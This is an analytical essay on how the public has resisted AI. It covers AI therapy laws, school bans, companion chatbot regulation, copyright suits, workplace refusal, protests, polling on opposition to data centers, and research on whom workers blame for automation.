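Illinois restricted AI therapy in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy there, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. They can still use it for scheduling, billing and, with a client's consent, tasks such as transcribing sessions. The state's professional regulator can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The legislature had the power to impose these limits, and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers helped by supporting the bill.

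The law affected products sold as therapy. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some apps had blocked users in states with such bans, while others were waiting for legal clarity. General chatbots are much harder to cover, because people can ask ChatGPT about their depression even if OpenAI doesn't advertise it as a therapist. Gottfried and colleagues found that one in ten American adults used chatbots for emotional support in February 2026. If Illinois is typical, about a million adults in the state were doing so six months after the law took effect.

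School districts also have authority over what happens on their premises. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest in the country, announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026, as Education Week reported that month. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while the Los Angeles moratorium covers all students. Both districts answer to elected officials, so parents and other voters could influence the decisions.

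New York City blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023, then dropped the policy four months later. During the block, students could still use the chatbot on their own phones or at home.

Fast Company Middle East's *The real reason people hate AI data centers so much* contrasts AI with smartphones, which schools can ban and parents can pledge not to buy because everyone can see them. A teacher can confiscate a phone but can't tell from a fluent essay written at home who wrote it. AI-writing detectors sometimes flag human writing and miss AI writing, and OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because it wasn't accurate enough. Schools can enforce a ban more reliably by having students write in class, because then they don't need to detect AI writing.

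### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are programs that act as friends or romantic partners. Parents have led much of the campaign to restrict these chatbots, although they don't use them themselves. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Other families also sued. In November 2025 the company stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters.

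A month earlier, California had passed a law on these products. Companies must tell users they are talking to a machine if users might otherwise think it was human, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the same day. It would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that this could amount to a total ban for minors. The law he signed lets both adults and children keep using companion chatbots, with more safeguards for children. Those extra safeguards apply only when a company knows that a user is a child.

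### Copyright suits

Authors, publishers and record companies can sue AI developers that copy their work. A court could order a developer to stop using a model, but these plaintiffs have mostly won money and licensing deals.

The largest settlement began with a suit by three authors against Anthropic. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training a model on lawfully purchased books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, and to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to withdraw any of its models. In the same week as the June ruling, another judge ruled for Meta in a similar case, partly because the plaintiffs offered little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books.

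Lawsuits have had more effect on smaller companies. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that sold a legal search tool, closed in early 2021 because it could not afford to defend itself against Thomson Reuters, which owns a competing service. The court didn't rule on the main copyright question until four years later. In October 2025 the AI music company Udio settled with Universal Music and stopped letting users download the songs they made, while the two companies planned a licensed service.

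Universal wanted to be paid for AI music, and a license did that better than a shutdown would have. People who object to AI music itself hold no copyright in Universal's recordings, so they could not have joined the negotiations.

### Refusing to use it

Workers without a union contract can still decline to use a program, and worry about AI is growing. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of American workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. The evidence about what such workers do varies in quality.

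The most quoted figure comes from Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses. In its 2025 survey, 31% of the 800 employees surveyed admitted to "sabotaging" their company's AI strategy. Writer's definition included refusing to use AI tools or their output, so it could cover an employee who preferred to write her own emails. The company also had a commercial reason to publicize a problem that it offers to solve.

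Better evidence comes from Gallup, which sells management advice but recruits its survey panel by random sampling. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports on a February 2026 study of 23,717 employees. At organizations that made AI available, 43% of nonusers said they were ethically opposed to it, and 46% preferred to keep working as they did. But 39% didn't believe AI could help with their work, so not using it is often a practical judgment. Frequent use was much more common among leaders (67%) than among employees who didn't manage anyone (46%), partly because leaders do more writing and planning.

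Workers can slow the adoption of a tool that needs their cooperation, such as a writing assistant, by refusing to use it. Refusal has much less effect on a customer service chatbot, which handles conversations before an employee sees them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that businesses using AI across more of their functions were more likely to report job cuts, while workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to cuts once the researchers accounted for broader use and investment. Employees therefore seem to have the most control over the uses that are less likely to threaten their jobs.

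Customers can refuse too. In April 2025 the language-learning company Duolingo announced that it would be "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Many users complained online, and some deleted the app. Duolingo still had 40% more daily users that spring than a year earlier, but growth was near the low end of its forecast, which its chief executive partly blamed on the controversy. In early 2026 a boycott of ChatGPT over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon helped the rival Claude reach the top of Apple's American app chart. Switching from one chatbot to another may hurt a company, but it doesn't reduce the use of AI.

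### Offices and people as targets

A few protesters have gone to AI companies' offices. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand that the company stop developing more powerful AI. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, later that month. Protesters at an office can attract attention and embarrass employees, but the company doesn't need their consent for the decisions it makes there, and blocking the doors doesn't interrupt a model that runs in data centers hundreds of miles away.

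A few people have threatened or attacked AI company staff. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat from a man once associated with the protest group Stop AI, which disavowed violence. The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in April 2026 allegedly then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Fast Company Middle East describes threats against AI workers as increasing but gives no count. The known cases fit Veilleux-Lepage's idea that attackers target people and buildings in place of a system with no obvious location, but they are too few to establish a trend.

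### Insiders and bystanders

Most of the people who restricted software already had a formal role in producing or using it. Writers did work that studios needed, districts run schools, therapists hold licenses, and record companies own recordings. By contrast, a resident who opposes a data center can usually speak at the hearing without working for the developer or owning any of the land. This suggests that bystanders have more opportunity to block physical sites than to restrict software.

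Insiders often want different things than bystanders do. Writers and record companies wanted credit, control and money, and they could get these while AI use continued. Many neighbors of a proposed data center don't want it built, and payment doesn't satisfy them. Insiders are also scarce in many workplaces, since only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. If an individual uses AI instead of hiring a professional, there may be no insider to object. In June 2025, about 4.5% of American adults, or 12 million people, reported such use in their households, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026).

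The pattern has several exceptions. Parents sued Character.AI and campaigned in public, which changed what the company offered to children. Anyone who can organize voters can press a state legislature to act, and legislatures can restrict software as easily as construction. Bystanders also lack power over some physical AI. A developer can build a data center by right without any vote, and San Diego's elected officials could not keep Waymo out.

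The biggest exception came in mid-2026, when the U.S. Commerce Department barred Anthropic from serving two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign nationals. Amazon had reported a possible way around Fable's safeguards, according to Platformer. Anthropic shut both models down for all users to be sure of complying. The department lifted the restrictions within weeks, after the company promised to detect and address security risks.

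No county board could have done anything comparable by refusing a building permit. A bank may be able to install a chatbot without public approval, but the company that supplies the model can switch it off for every customer, and a national government can order the company to do so. The public can influence that decision only indirectly. Officials acted on a security concern that Amazon had raised, without a hearing or petition. Users could also switch to other models, so the order interrupted two products and left most AI use unaffected.

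### Enforcing rules on something hard to see

Many restrictions depend on someone noticing AI use. A union, for example, can't easily file a grievance over a program its members don't know about. Often even the employer doesn't notice. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers sometimes use AI at businesses that have not formally adopted it. Employees may also be unaware of what their employer uses. One in five don't know whether their organization has integrated AI, according to Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

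Hollywood's rules are also hard to enforce. The writers' contract requires studios to disclose AI-generated material and writers to get a studio's consent before using AI, but a script that someone improved with a chatbot looks like any other script. Synthetic performers are easier to police because the union and the audience can see them on screen. Similarly, Illinois can find an app that advertises therapy, but it can't monitor what people type into a general-purpose chatbot.

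Rules on AI software are easier to enforce against suppliers than against users. A few companies run the most capable models on computers they control, so a regulator can check whether a model is available without examining each customer. This doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government can stop a developer from releasing a new version, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

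Schneier and Sanders propose taxing AI computation so that the public gets some of the profit and AI companies pay for more of the environmental damage. A tax collected at data centers would apply to AI software without anyone monitoring how people use it. It would miss models that run on people's own phones and computers, which Schneier and Sanders expect to become more common.

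## What polls say people object to

Americans turned against data centers so quickly that many observers doubt the buildings themselves are the reason. According to the proxy explanation, people who oppose data centers are mainly angry about AI, technology companies or the economy. Masley, the blogger who thinks rejected projects usually move elsewhere, argues that most opponents object to the buildings, or at least to what they have heard about them. Both sides rely on polls, which give different estimates of how many opponents there are.

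### A clear change and an uncertain level

Heatmap has repeatedly asked registered voters whether they would support or oppose a data center near where they live. In August 2025, 43% were in support and 42% were opposed, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. TechSpot's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* reports that 71% were opposed by May 2026. Heatmap surveyed 2,045 voters between August 8 and 13, 2026, and NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that 75% were opposed, including more than 60% strongly. Heatmap has described the change as more than 40 points, but the share opposed rose by 33 points.

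Other polls found very different levels of opposition. In March 2026, 71% of adults opposed AI data centers in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. But the consulting firm Milltown Partners, which advises AI companies, surveyed 6,872 registered voters in mid-May and found 38% in support and 34% opposed, Axios reports. Heatmap's figure for opposition that month was more than twice Milltown's.

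Some of the gap between polls probably comes from how pollsters ask. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) describes a poll that ITIF, a technology policy think tank, ran with the research firm Public First. In that poll, 46% were opposed and 28% took neither side, while Heatmap found 75% opposed the same week. A quarter of respondents also took neither side in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), which offered that answer explicitly. People who lean against a data center can choose a middle answer if there is one, but that can't explain the whole gap. The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a survey of 3,200 adults, offered "no opinion" and still found 65% opposed.

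Poll questions can also favor one answer. Rasmussen Reports told likely voters that data centers were "needed to meet the demand" for AI before asking them about one in their community (Rasmussen Reports, *Questions*, 2026). In response, 39% were in support and 52% were opposed (Rasmussen Reports, *Data Centers*).

| Pollster | When | Who | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Aug 2025 | Registered voters | 43% | 42% |
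| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb–Mar 2026 | Adults | 21% | 49% |
| Gallup | Mar 2026 | Adults | about 25% | 71% |
| Milltown Partners | May 2026 | Registered voters | 38% | 34% |
| Heatmap | May 2026 | Registered voters | 21% | 71% |
| UVA National Security Institute | June 2026 | Adults | under 20% | 65% |
| Rasmussen Reports | June 2026 | Likely voters | 39% | 52% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | Adults | 14% | 61% |
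| ITIF | Aug 2026 | Adults | 26% | 46% |
| Heatmap | Aug 2026 | Registered voters | | 75% |

Both series in this table show opposition rising steeply. Comparisons within one pollster's series are safer than estimates of the true level of opposition, which the table can't establish.

Many opponents may also accept data centers on some terms. In July, ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) offered 2,202 registered voters three positions. 42% wanted stronger rules to protect residents and disclosure of energy use, 29% wanted to limit construction, and 14% thought communities should simply support it. Someone who chose the stronger rules could easily also tell Heatmap that she opposes a data center near her home.

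### The reasons people give

Masley first argues that opponents of data centers rarely mention AI when pollsters ask for their reasons. In a July 2026 Fox News poll he cites, most of the "primary reasons" people gave concerned the buildings' immediate effects. When Gallup let people explain in their own words in April, half of the opponents mentioned data centers' use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, and about one in five mentioned the local quality of life. The most common words in the University of Virginia survey's written answers were "water", "resources" and "environment".

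Pew Research Center found similar beliefs in the general public in January 2026. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) reports that 39% of Americans thought data centers harmed the environment and 4% thought they helped it. For home energy costs, 38% thought the effect was bad and 6% thought it was good. In a later Pew survey, 43% called data centers a major reason for rising power bills, according to The Verge Today's *Ai data centers gallup survey 70 percent opposition* (2026).

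Between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI. Gallup sorted their written answers into categories, with 14% of opponents under negative views of AI and 13% under specific concerns about AI, and Masley could not find out how many people fell under both. Some overlap is likely, because Gallup's categories add up to well over 100% and many people must have given more than one reason. Masley concludes that at least three-quarters of opponents didn't mention AI, though the share would be 73% if there were no overlap.

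But people may leave out a reason that influenced them. The University of Virginia survey also asked how much five factors, including AI development, had influenced respondents' judgments. Close to 80% of both supporters and opponents had considered all five. So most people agree that AI affected their opinion if a pollster suggests it, but few bring it up themselves. Neither method establishes how much AI mattered, because people may say yes to everything on a list, and those asked for their primary reason have no chance to give a second.

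People can also be wrong about their own motives. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, then said they chose it for its quality. Opponents of data centers have another reason to talk about water, since a zoning board can act more easily on a complaint about water than on one about superintelligence.

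Masley replies that taking voters at their word is more respectful than guessing at their secret beliefs, which usually turn out to match the guesser's own. The warning is fair, and he applies it to himself, admitting that his own explanation would be convenient for him. But being respectful to voters isn't evidence that their stated reasons are complete.

Another approach is to see which attitudes go along with opposition. Gallup found that 78% of people who worried about the environment opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of those who didn't. The gap was much smaller for worry about energy supplies and prices, at 73% to 65%. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed. They tend to be pessimistic about other kinds of building too, but the gap is far wider for data centers. The same slides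 report that resources are the top worry when people have to choose, so a single survey can support both sides.

### Popular companies and popular warehouses

Masley argues that people don't oppose data centers to punish the technology companies behind them, because they dislike the companies much less than the buildings. In polls he cites, 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon. The figure for Meta is higher, at 22%, but its overall rating is still 13 points positive, while the rating for data centers is 60 points negative.

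These ratings may mostly reflect how people feel about search results and parcel deliveries. Voters are more hostile when the question is about power. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52% called Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% chose government. In 2019, 58% chose government and 35% chose Big Tech. Masley suspects that any industry with "big" in front of its name would poll badly. That may well be true, but the name can't explain the 28-point shift in the margin since 2019.

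Amazon's warehouses are better evidence for him. Blocking them would hurt Amazon's business more directly than blocking its data centers, yet in the Public First poll, supporters of a local warehouse outnumbered opponents by 21 points, while opponents of a data center outnumbered supporters by 20.

*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes an experiment in which University of Virginia researchers randomly assigned 809 adults to consider a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill within 10 miles of home. People liked the warehouse most, followed by the nuclear plant, the data center and the landfill. One in three people who considered the warehouse mentioned jobs without prompting, always favorably. Only 15% of those who considered the data center mentioned jobs, and a fifth of them doubted that the jobs would come.

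The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) interprets this as support for the proxy explanation, that people assessing a data center are judging the whole AI industry. Maura Austin, one of the researchers, made the same case in Kutner (2026), *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*. Respondents did rate data center developers as the most opportunistic of the four kinds of builder, meaning the most willing to break promises and hurt the community.

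The results fit a local explanation at least as well. Willingness to accept a facility depended largely on whether people expected it to benefit their town, and they expected the least local benefit from data centers. Data centers were also the only facility that people expected to benefit the state more than the town, and the country more than the state. People usually object to nearby projects for this reason. And because warehouses and data centers differ in jobs, noise, water and many other ways, the experiment can't show how much of the gap is due to AI. With about 200 people per facility, a difference of less than roughly 10 percentage points could also be due to chance.

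### Steady concern about AI

Masley's other main argument is that opposition to data centers soared within a year, while the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed about the same since ChatGPT appeared. In Pew's surveys, that share leveled off somewhat later. It rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52% the following August. But it was still about 50% in 2025, so the rise ended well before opposition to data centers soared.

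The Annenberg surveys are stronger evidence because they measured attitudes toward local data centers and toward AI at the same times. Between early spring and summer 2026, opposition to a local data center rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting AI to harm the country over the next ten years was 42% in spring and 39% in summer, a difference too small to be meaningful. The share wanting more AI regulation stayed at 68%.

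Steady dislike of AI can't by itself cause a sudden rise in opposition to data centers, but it can contribute to one if people learn that a building they had ignored exists to run AI. Attitudes may have been less steady among young people. Masley notes that their concern about AI has grown, and Annenberg found the most opposition among adults under 30, at 70%. Gallup, however, found no meaningful difference by age.

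Timing is also a problem for Masley's explanation. He blames years of news stories about water and electricity, some of them wrong. In one case, a 267% increase in a wholesale electricity price near a closed nuclear plant became a claim about household bills. But most of those stories appeared from 2023 to 2025, and voters were still evenly split in August 2025.

People also expected data centers to cause harm before they turned against them. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans for Harvard in November 2025, 66% expected a nearby data center to raise electricity prices and 58% expected more pollution. Yet the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that support for data centers in the survey averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored lower than car factories (0.57) and warehouses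 (0.61) but much higher than petrochemical plants (0.37).

Belief in the benefits balanced the harms then, with nearly two-thirds of people expecting long-term jobs and about as many expecting economic growth. In the Virginia experiment a year later, data centers ranked last for local benefits. The two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is loose, but belief in the jobs may have fallen as much as worry about water grew. In the Harvard data, support was most closely tied to beliefs about quality of life, which mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor. Accounting for these and other beliefs cut the apparent importance of electricity prices by about half.

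### Testing the proxy explanation

In Axios' *The coming data center comms offensive*, OpenAI's Drew Pusateri called data centers an "avatar" for wider fears about AI and technology. He added that if that is right, it is unclear how much companies can gain by improving their record on water or noise. In NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution sees similar fears, including of job losses and human extinction.

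Axios reports that in an April 2026 Pew survey, living near an existing or planned data center made little difference to people's views. This is weak evidence for the proxy explanation, because people who don't live near a data center can still oppose one for reasons other than AI. For example, they can learn from the news that data centers use a lot of water. Milltown's finding that 8% of opponents know of a data center near home is even weaker evidence, because supporters may be no more likely to know of one.

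Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else, and in 2023, 69% of its voters were comfortable with a new one in their community. The Spokesman-Review reports that this share has since fallen steeply. But support has also fallen steeply in places with hardly any data centers, so Virginia's drop is weak evidence that living near them makes people object.

People who organize against data centers may have different motives from people who disapprove of them in polls. Quart (2026) found in *The Accidental Activists of Data Center Alley* that activists in Northern Virginia joined mostly to protect their homes and private communities. Local motives could therefore explain who goes to hearings, even if anger about AI explains much of the national disapproval.

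The proxy explanation gets more support from a Public First poll that asked whether people supported building more data centers in America for different purposes. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 18 points when the data centers were for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, but opponents led by 2 points when they were for training AI models. That 20-point difference was 26 points among people planning to vote Democrat and 13 among those planning to vote Republican.

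Masley suggests that people may reasonably assume AI data centers are larger and use more resources. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because, in the same survey, an office for a new American AI laboratory had net support of only 5 points, less than data centers for banking or government records, even though it needs no cooling towers or gas turbines. People seem to dislike the building's purpose to some degree, whatever its size or resource use.

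The same survey gives a rough idea of how much location matters. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 20 points when the question was about a data center in the respondent's own community, with no purpose specified, and by 2 points when it was about AI training centers somewhere in America. If people already picture AI when they hear "data center", moving the building close to home lowers net support by about 18 points, and using it for AI lowers it by about 20. The questions differ in other ways, so these numbers could easily be off by several points, but they suggest that neither location nor AI is the only cause of the opposition.

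Garimella bases the proxy explanation partly on distrust. In one reporter's account, residents rejected every corporate promise, whether about cooling, jobs or taxes, without disputing the details. He infers that their anger must come from something other than the practical complaints. That doesn't follow, because distrust explains why they rejected the promises, whatever they were afraid of losing. Someone who cares a great deal about her well, for example, has every reason to reject a promise about water from a company she doesn't trust.

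Several groups have polled people on whether certain conditions would make them more willing to accept a data center. The AI Policy Institute, which favors stronger rules on AI, found in June 2026 that 57% of likely voters wanted to keep out a data center with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when it came with safety guardrails (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, 2026). *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026), from the clean energy campaign Climate Power, found that voters favored data centers by 25 points when clean energy powered them. Each group found that the condition it favors helped, but any reassuring condition probably would. Masley reported that using recycled water raised support by 31 points in another survey, then withdrew the claim when a reader pointed out that 31% of people had merely become more supportive.

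The University of Virginia survey asked nonsupporters what one-time tax rebate would get them to support a local data center. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would not accept even $1 million. Most nonsupporters would therefore support one for enough money, at least in a hypothetical deal. But their answers don't reliably separate people who object on principle from people who object to the cost. Someone who hates AI might still take the $10,000, knowing that the company would build the data center elsewhere if she refused.

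Comparing heavy AI users with nonusers also tests the proxy explanation. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet 64% of the nonusers and 60% of the heavy users opposed a local data center. This small difference rules out views of AI as the dominant cause of opposition, but it is compatible with a moderate effect like the one Public First measured. If expecting harm from AI made a person 20 points more likely to oppose a data center, heavy users, who are 25 points less likely to expect harm, would be only 0.25 × 20 = 5 points less opposed. The observed difference is 4 points.

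Masley's view fits the reasons people give and the popularity of warehouses, while the proxy explanation fits the penalty for AI training. The evidence best supports a mix of the two, in which people object mainly because they expect a data center to do their town more harm than good, and their dislike of AI makes them less willing to accept it.

### What people write on Reddit

Polls only capture answers to pollsters' questions, so Koyama and colleagues studied what people wrote unprompted on Reddit. They searched for terms such as "data center" and kept 798 posts with 102,328 comments, mostly from 2025 and January 2026. They used a language model, DeepSeek v3.1, to classify each post as for data centers, against them or neither. Posts against outnumbered posts in favor by about 2.6 to 1 and drew 8.5 times as many comments.

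The researchers grouped the 243 opposing posts they analyzed by argument:

| Theme of opposing posts | Share |
|---|---|
| Use and scarcity of resources | 42.8% |
| Disputed approvals and secrecy | 34.2% |
| Political calls for a pause | 12.8% |
| Who pays and who benefits | 8.2% |
| No clear group | 2.1% |

None of the groups is about AI itself, which seems to support Masley, but the method made that result more likely. The researchers told DeepSeek, the model that labeled the posts, to count a post as opposed if it raised concerns about water, electricity, costs or health, so resource complaints were bound to fill the category. They also grouped DeepSeek's one- or two-sentence explanations of its labels rather than the posts themselves, and those explanations could leave out a passing remark about AI. The political group includes posts about Bernie Sanders's call for a pause, which he wants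 partly because of AI's wider dangers.

The study also can't compare anger at data centers with anger at software, because its search terms would miss a furious post about chatbots that didn't mention data centers. Reddit's users aren't typical of the public, and some of the posts concern Canadian projects. The labels are also imperfect. When the researchers looked for themes among the 96 posts labeled favorable, they kept only 12, discarding the rest because they fit no theme or seemed mislabeled. The true ratio of opposition to support could be higher than 2.6 to 1. The collection ended in January 2026, before the months when opposition grew most in the polls.

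A third of the opposing posts in the study were about how officials and developers had made decisions, including their secrecy. Gallup's published categories don't clearly show this complaint. One of the most popular stories was about a Wyoming data center that would use five times as much power as the state's residents, for a customer nobody could identify.

### Robotaxis, jobs and privacy

People dislike some kinds of physical AI less than they dislike data centers. When Pew asked Americans about driverless cars in late 2021, 44% thought their widespread use would be bad for society and 26% thought it would be good. Those results are far less negative than recent ones for data centers. But Pew ran the poll before most Americans could have ridden in a robotaxi, so opinion may have changed in either direction.

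People hold this milder view of robotaxis even though 85% of respondents in a University of California San Diego survey expected driverless vehicles to cause unemployment among drivers. So fear of job losses alone doesn't produce the hostility that data centers face. Robotaxis offer passengers a ride in return, but people who live near a data center get no benefit they couldn't get from one in another state.

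People also worry about AI when there is no building to object to, such as when it is used at work. In a Pew survey from October 2024, 52% of American workers were worried about how employers would use AI in the future, and 36% were hopeful. Annenberg's summer survey allows a more direct comparison because it asked the same people about a local data center and about AI's likely effects in other areas.

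| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Net rating (points) |
|---|---|
| AI's effect on privacy and data security | −63 |
| AI's effect on children's safety online | −50 |
| A new data center in the area | −47 |
| AI's effect on employment and jobs | −46 |
| AI's effect on the country over ten years | −21 |
| AI's effect on medical research | +41 |

The data center rating is support minus opposition, while the others are expected benefit minus expected harm, so they don't measure exactly the same thing. A person may expect AI to damage privacy without wanting to ban it. Still, Americans are about as negative about AI's effect on jobs as about a data center nearby, and more negative about its effect on privacy. Most of the harms covered by the other ratings would come through software.

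So people probably don't dislike physical AI more in general, but they seem to act on their dislike more when there is something local to refuse, as the November 2026 ballot results suggest. Robotaxis fit this pattern, since officials kept them out of New York and Boston even though public disapproval seems to have been milder. Six in ten of Annenberg's heavy AI users oppose a data center in their area but still use the software many times a month.

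## Studies of whom people blame when machines take jobs

People may resist AI software less than data centers because those who lose work to a machine don't blame the machine, or don't think blaming it would help. Economists and political scientists were studying whom these workers blame before ChatGPT existed, mostly in cases involving factory robots. Those robots are as physical as data centers, but few outsiders see them.

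### Blaming foreigners

In 2016, American workers whose jobs were easier to automate were more hostile to free trade agreements and immigration. Wu found this pattern in a national election survey in which about 2,650 people described their jobs in enough detail to estimate each job's risk of automation. Losses from trade can't fully explain the pattern, because it also appeared among teachers, restaurant servers and others whose work faces little competition from imports. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) cites Wu among the researchers who have interpreted the pattern as misplaced blame.

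But the survey included no questions about whom these people blamed. Jobs that are easy to automate differ from other jobs in many ways, and Wu accounted for education, income, party and several other factors but may not have accounted for every difference.

In three experiments, published as *No Rage Against the Machines*, the political scientist Baobao Zhang tested whether people become less hostile to foreigners when shown evidence that automation is the greater threat to jobs. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), the evidence didn't change participants' views on immigration and trade or make them more supportive of retraining programs. Ladreit notes that it did correct their beliefs about the threat to American jobs, so they had apparently understood it. Zhang suggests that people may feel threatened by immigrants for reasons that have little to do with the economy.

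People also seem to find job losses more acceptable when a machine causes them. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book of experiments, found that people reacted less strongly when workers lost their jobs to technology than when they lost them to offshoring, outsourcing or temporary foreign workers. Ladreit describes a similar result from the economists Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik. In their study, reading about layoffs caused by trade made people much more protectionist, while reading about layoffs caused by automation had relatively small effects on what they wanted the government to do.

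### Robots and turnout

Industrial robots seem to have made Americans less likely to vote. In *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) studied how turnout changed across counties from 2000 to 2008 and from 2008 to 2016. They estimated each area's gain in robots by multiplying each industry's share of local jobs by the growth in that industry's robots per worker, then adding up the results. For example, if car makers employ 20% of an area's workers and add 10 robots per thousand workers, they contribute 2 robots per thousand workers to the area's total.

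A local change, such as a weakening union, could affect both robot use and voting. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the spread of robots in five European countries to predict where American companies would install them.

One more robot per thousand workers lowered turnout by about one percentage point. An earlier draft, *Robots, China and Polls* (2021), estimated the effect at 0.64 points in presidential elections, so the size of the estimate depends on the method. By the later estimate, each additional robot reduced the number of voters by about 13. Other research estimates that a robot eliminates about six jobs, so the effect on turnout seems to extend beyond the workers who are replaced.

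Competition from Chinese imports did not reduce turnout, even though it lowered incomes at least as much as robots did. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in robots lowered annual household income by $571 per adult, compared with $762 for a typical increase in imports. So lost income alone can't explain why robots reduced turnout.

The researchers also found that people whose risk of being replaced by robots was one standard deviation higher were about 12 percentage points less likely to have voted. This evidence is weaker because of how they measured risk. People may already have changed jobs to escape automation, so the researchers estimated each person's risk from characteristics such as age, education and father's occupation. But the children of manual workers might vote less often for other reasons, and the researchers would then have wrongly attributed the difference to robots.

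Chugunova and colleagues ran an online experiment with 835 Americans in early 2021 to find out why robots and imports had different effects. Each participant read a newspaper-style article that attributed layoffs at a manufacturing plant to labor-saving technology, foreign competition or a management reorganization.

| Response | Automation | Foreign competition | Reorganization |
|---|---|---|---|
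| The layoffs were inevitable | 49.5% | 30.3% | 36.8% |
| The federal government could have prevented them | 6% | 21% | 3% |
| The government should do nothing | 9% | 5% | 11% |

The researchers conclude that people affected by automation see less point in voting because they doubt that the government can help. The table suggests a slightly different interpretation, that trade is the unusual case, since hardly anyone thought the federal government could have prevented layoffs from a reorganization either. People know that governments can impose tariffs, but they may not know of any comparable way to stop a company from buying robots.

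Participants agreed more strongly that politicians pay too little attention to the problem when the article blamed automation than when it blamed trade. They rated voting as very important whichever article they read, averaging 6.3 out of 7. The experiment shows that people consider automation harder to stop than trade, but it doesn't show that this belief keeps them from voting.

Campaigns and unions may also have contributed to lower turnout. The same study found that presidential campaigns ran fewer and cheaper advertisements in areas that had gained more robots. Its estimate of the effect on turnout accounted for advertising, but not for every way a party can neglect voters. *Unions and robots*, which covers 2004 to 2014, found that robots reduced union membership, and that one more robot per thousand workers made members of Congress two percentage points less likely to vote with unions.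 American unions work hard to get their members to vote, so turnout may have fallen partly because fewer workers belonged to one.

### Layoffs that seem justified

Ladreit's own experiment, conducted in August and September 2022, tested whether people want different policies when they know machines caused a layoff. The sample of 2,977 people matched the American population on age, race, income and several other characteristics. Some participants read that a food manufacturer was laying off 20% of its workers and replacing them with machines. Others read about the same layoffs without being told the cause.

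Knowing the cause made no significant difference to support for helping workers, for taxing or regulating companies, or for restricting trade and immigration. The study was large enough to detect a difference as small as 0.13 standard deviations, but it could have missed a smaller one.

Among participants who were given no cause for the layoffs, about three-quarters supported retraining and financial help for the workers, and 84% thought companies should be responsible for helping them. Learning that a machine was responsible added almost nothing to people's support for help.

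It even made some people more sympathetic to the company. The share who said firms are justified in replacing workers with robots that do better work at lower cost rose 4.2 percentage points, from about 36%. Participants also worried more about American jobs in general, but not about their own. If people think a practice is legitimate and will happen to somebody else, they have little reason to organize against it.

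Ladreit also found some evidence of misplaced blame. People who said they had lost a job to robots or foreign competition were more likely than others to support restrictions on trade and immigration, but only if they had not read that automation caused the layoffs. This doesn't fit well with Zhang's results. Zhang gave people general information about the threat from automation, while Ladreit described a particular layoff, which may have affected people more if they had been laid off themselves.

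Ladreit found that favorable views of the government's effectiveness lowered support for intervention. This also fits poorly with the theory that people give up on politics because they doubt the government can help. If that theory were right, people who think the government is effective should want it to do more about automation. But someone might think the government is well run in general and still doubt that it can keep robots out of a factory.

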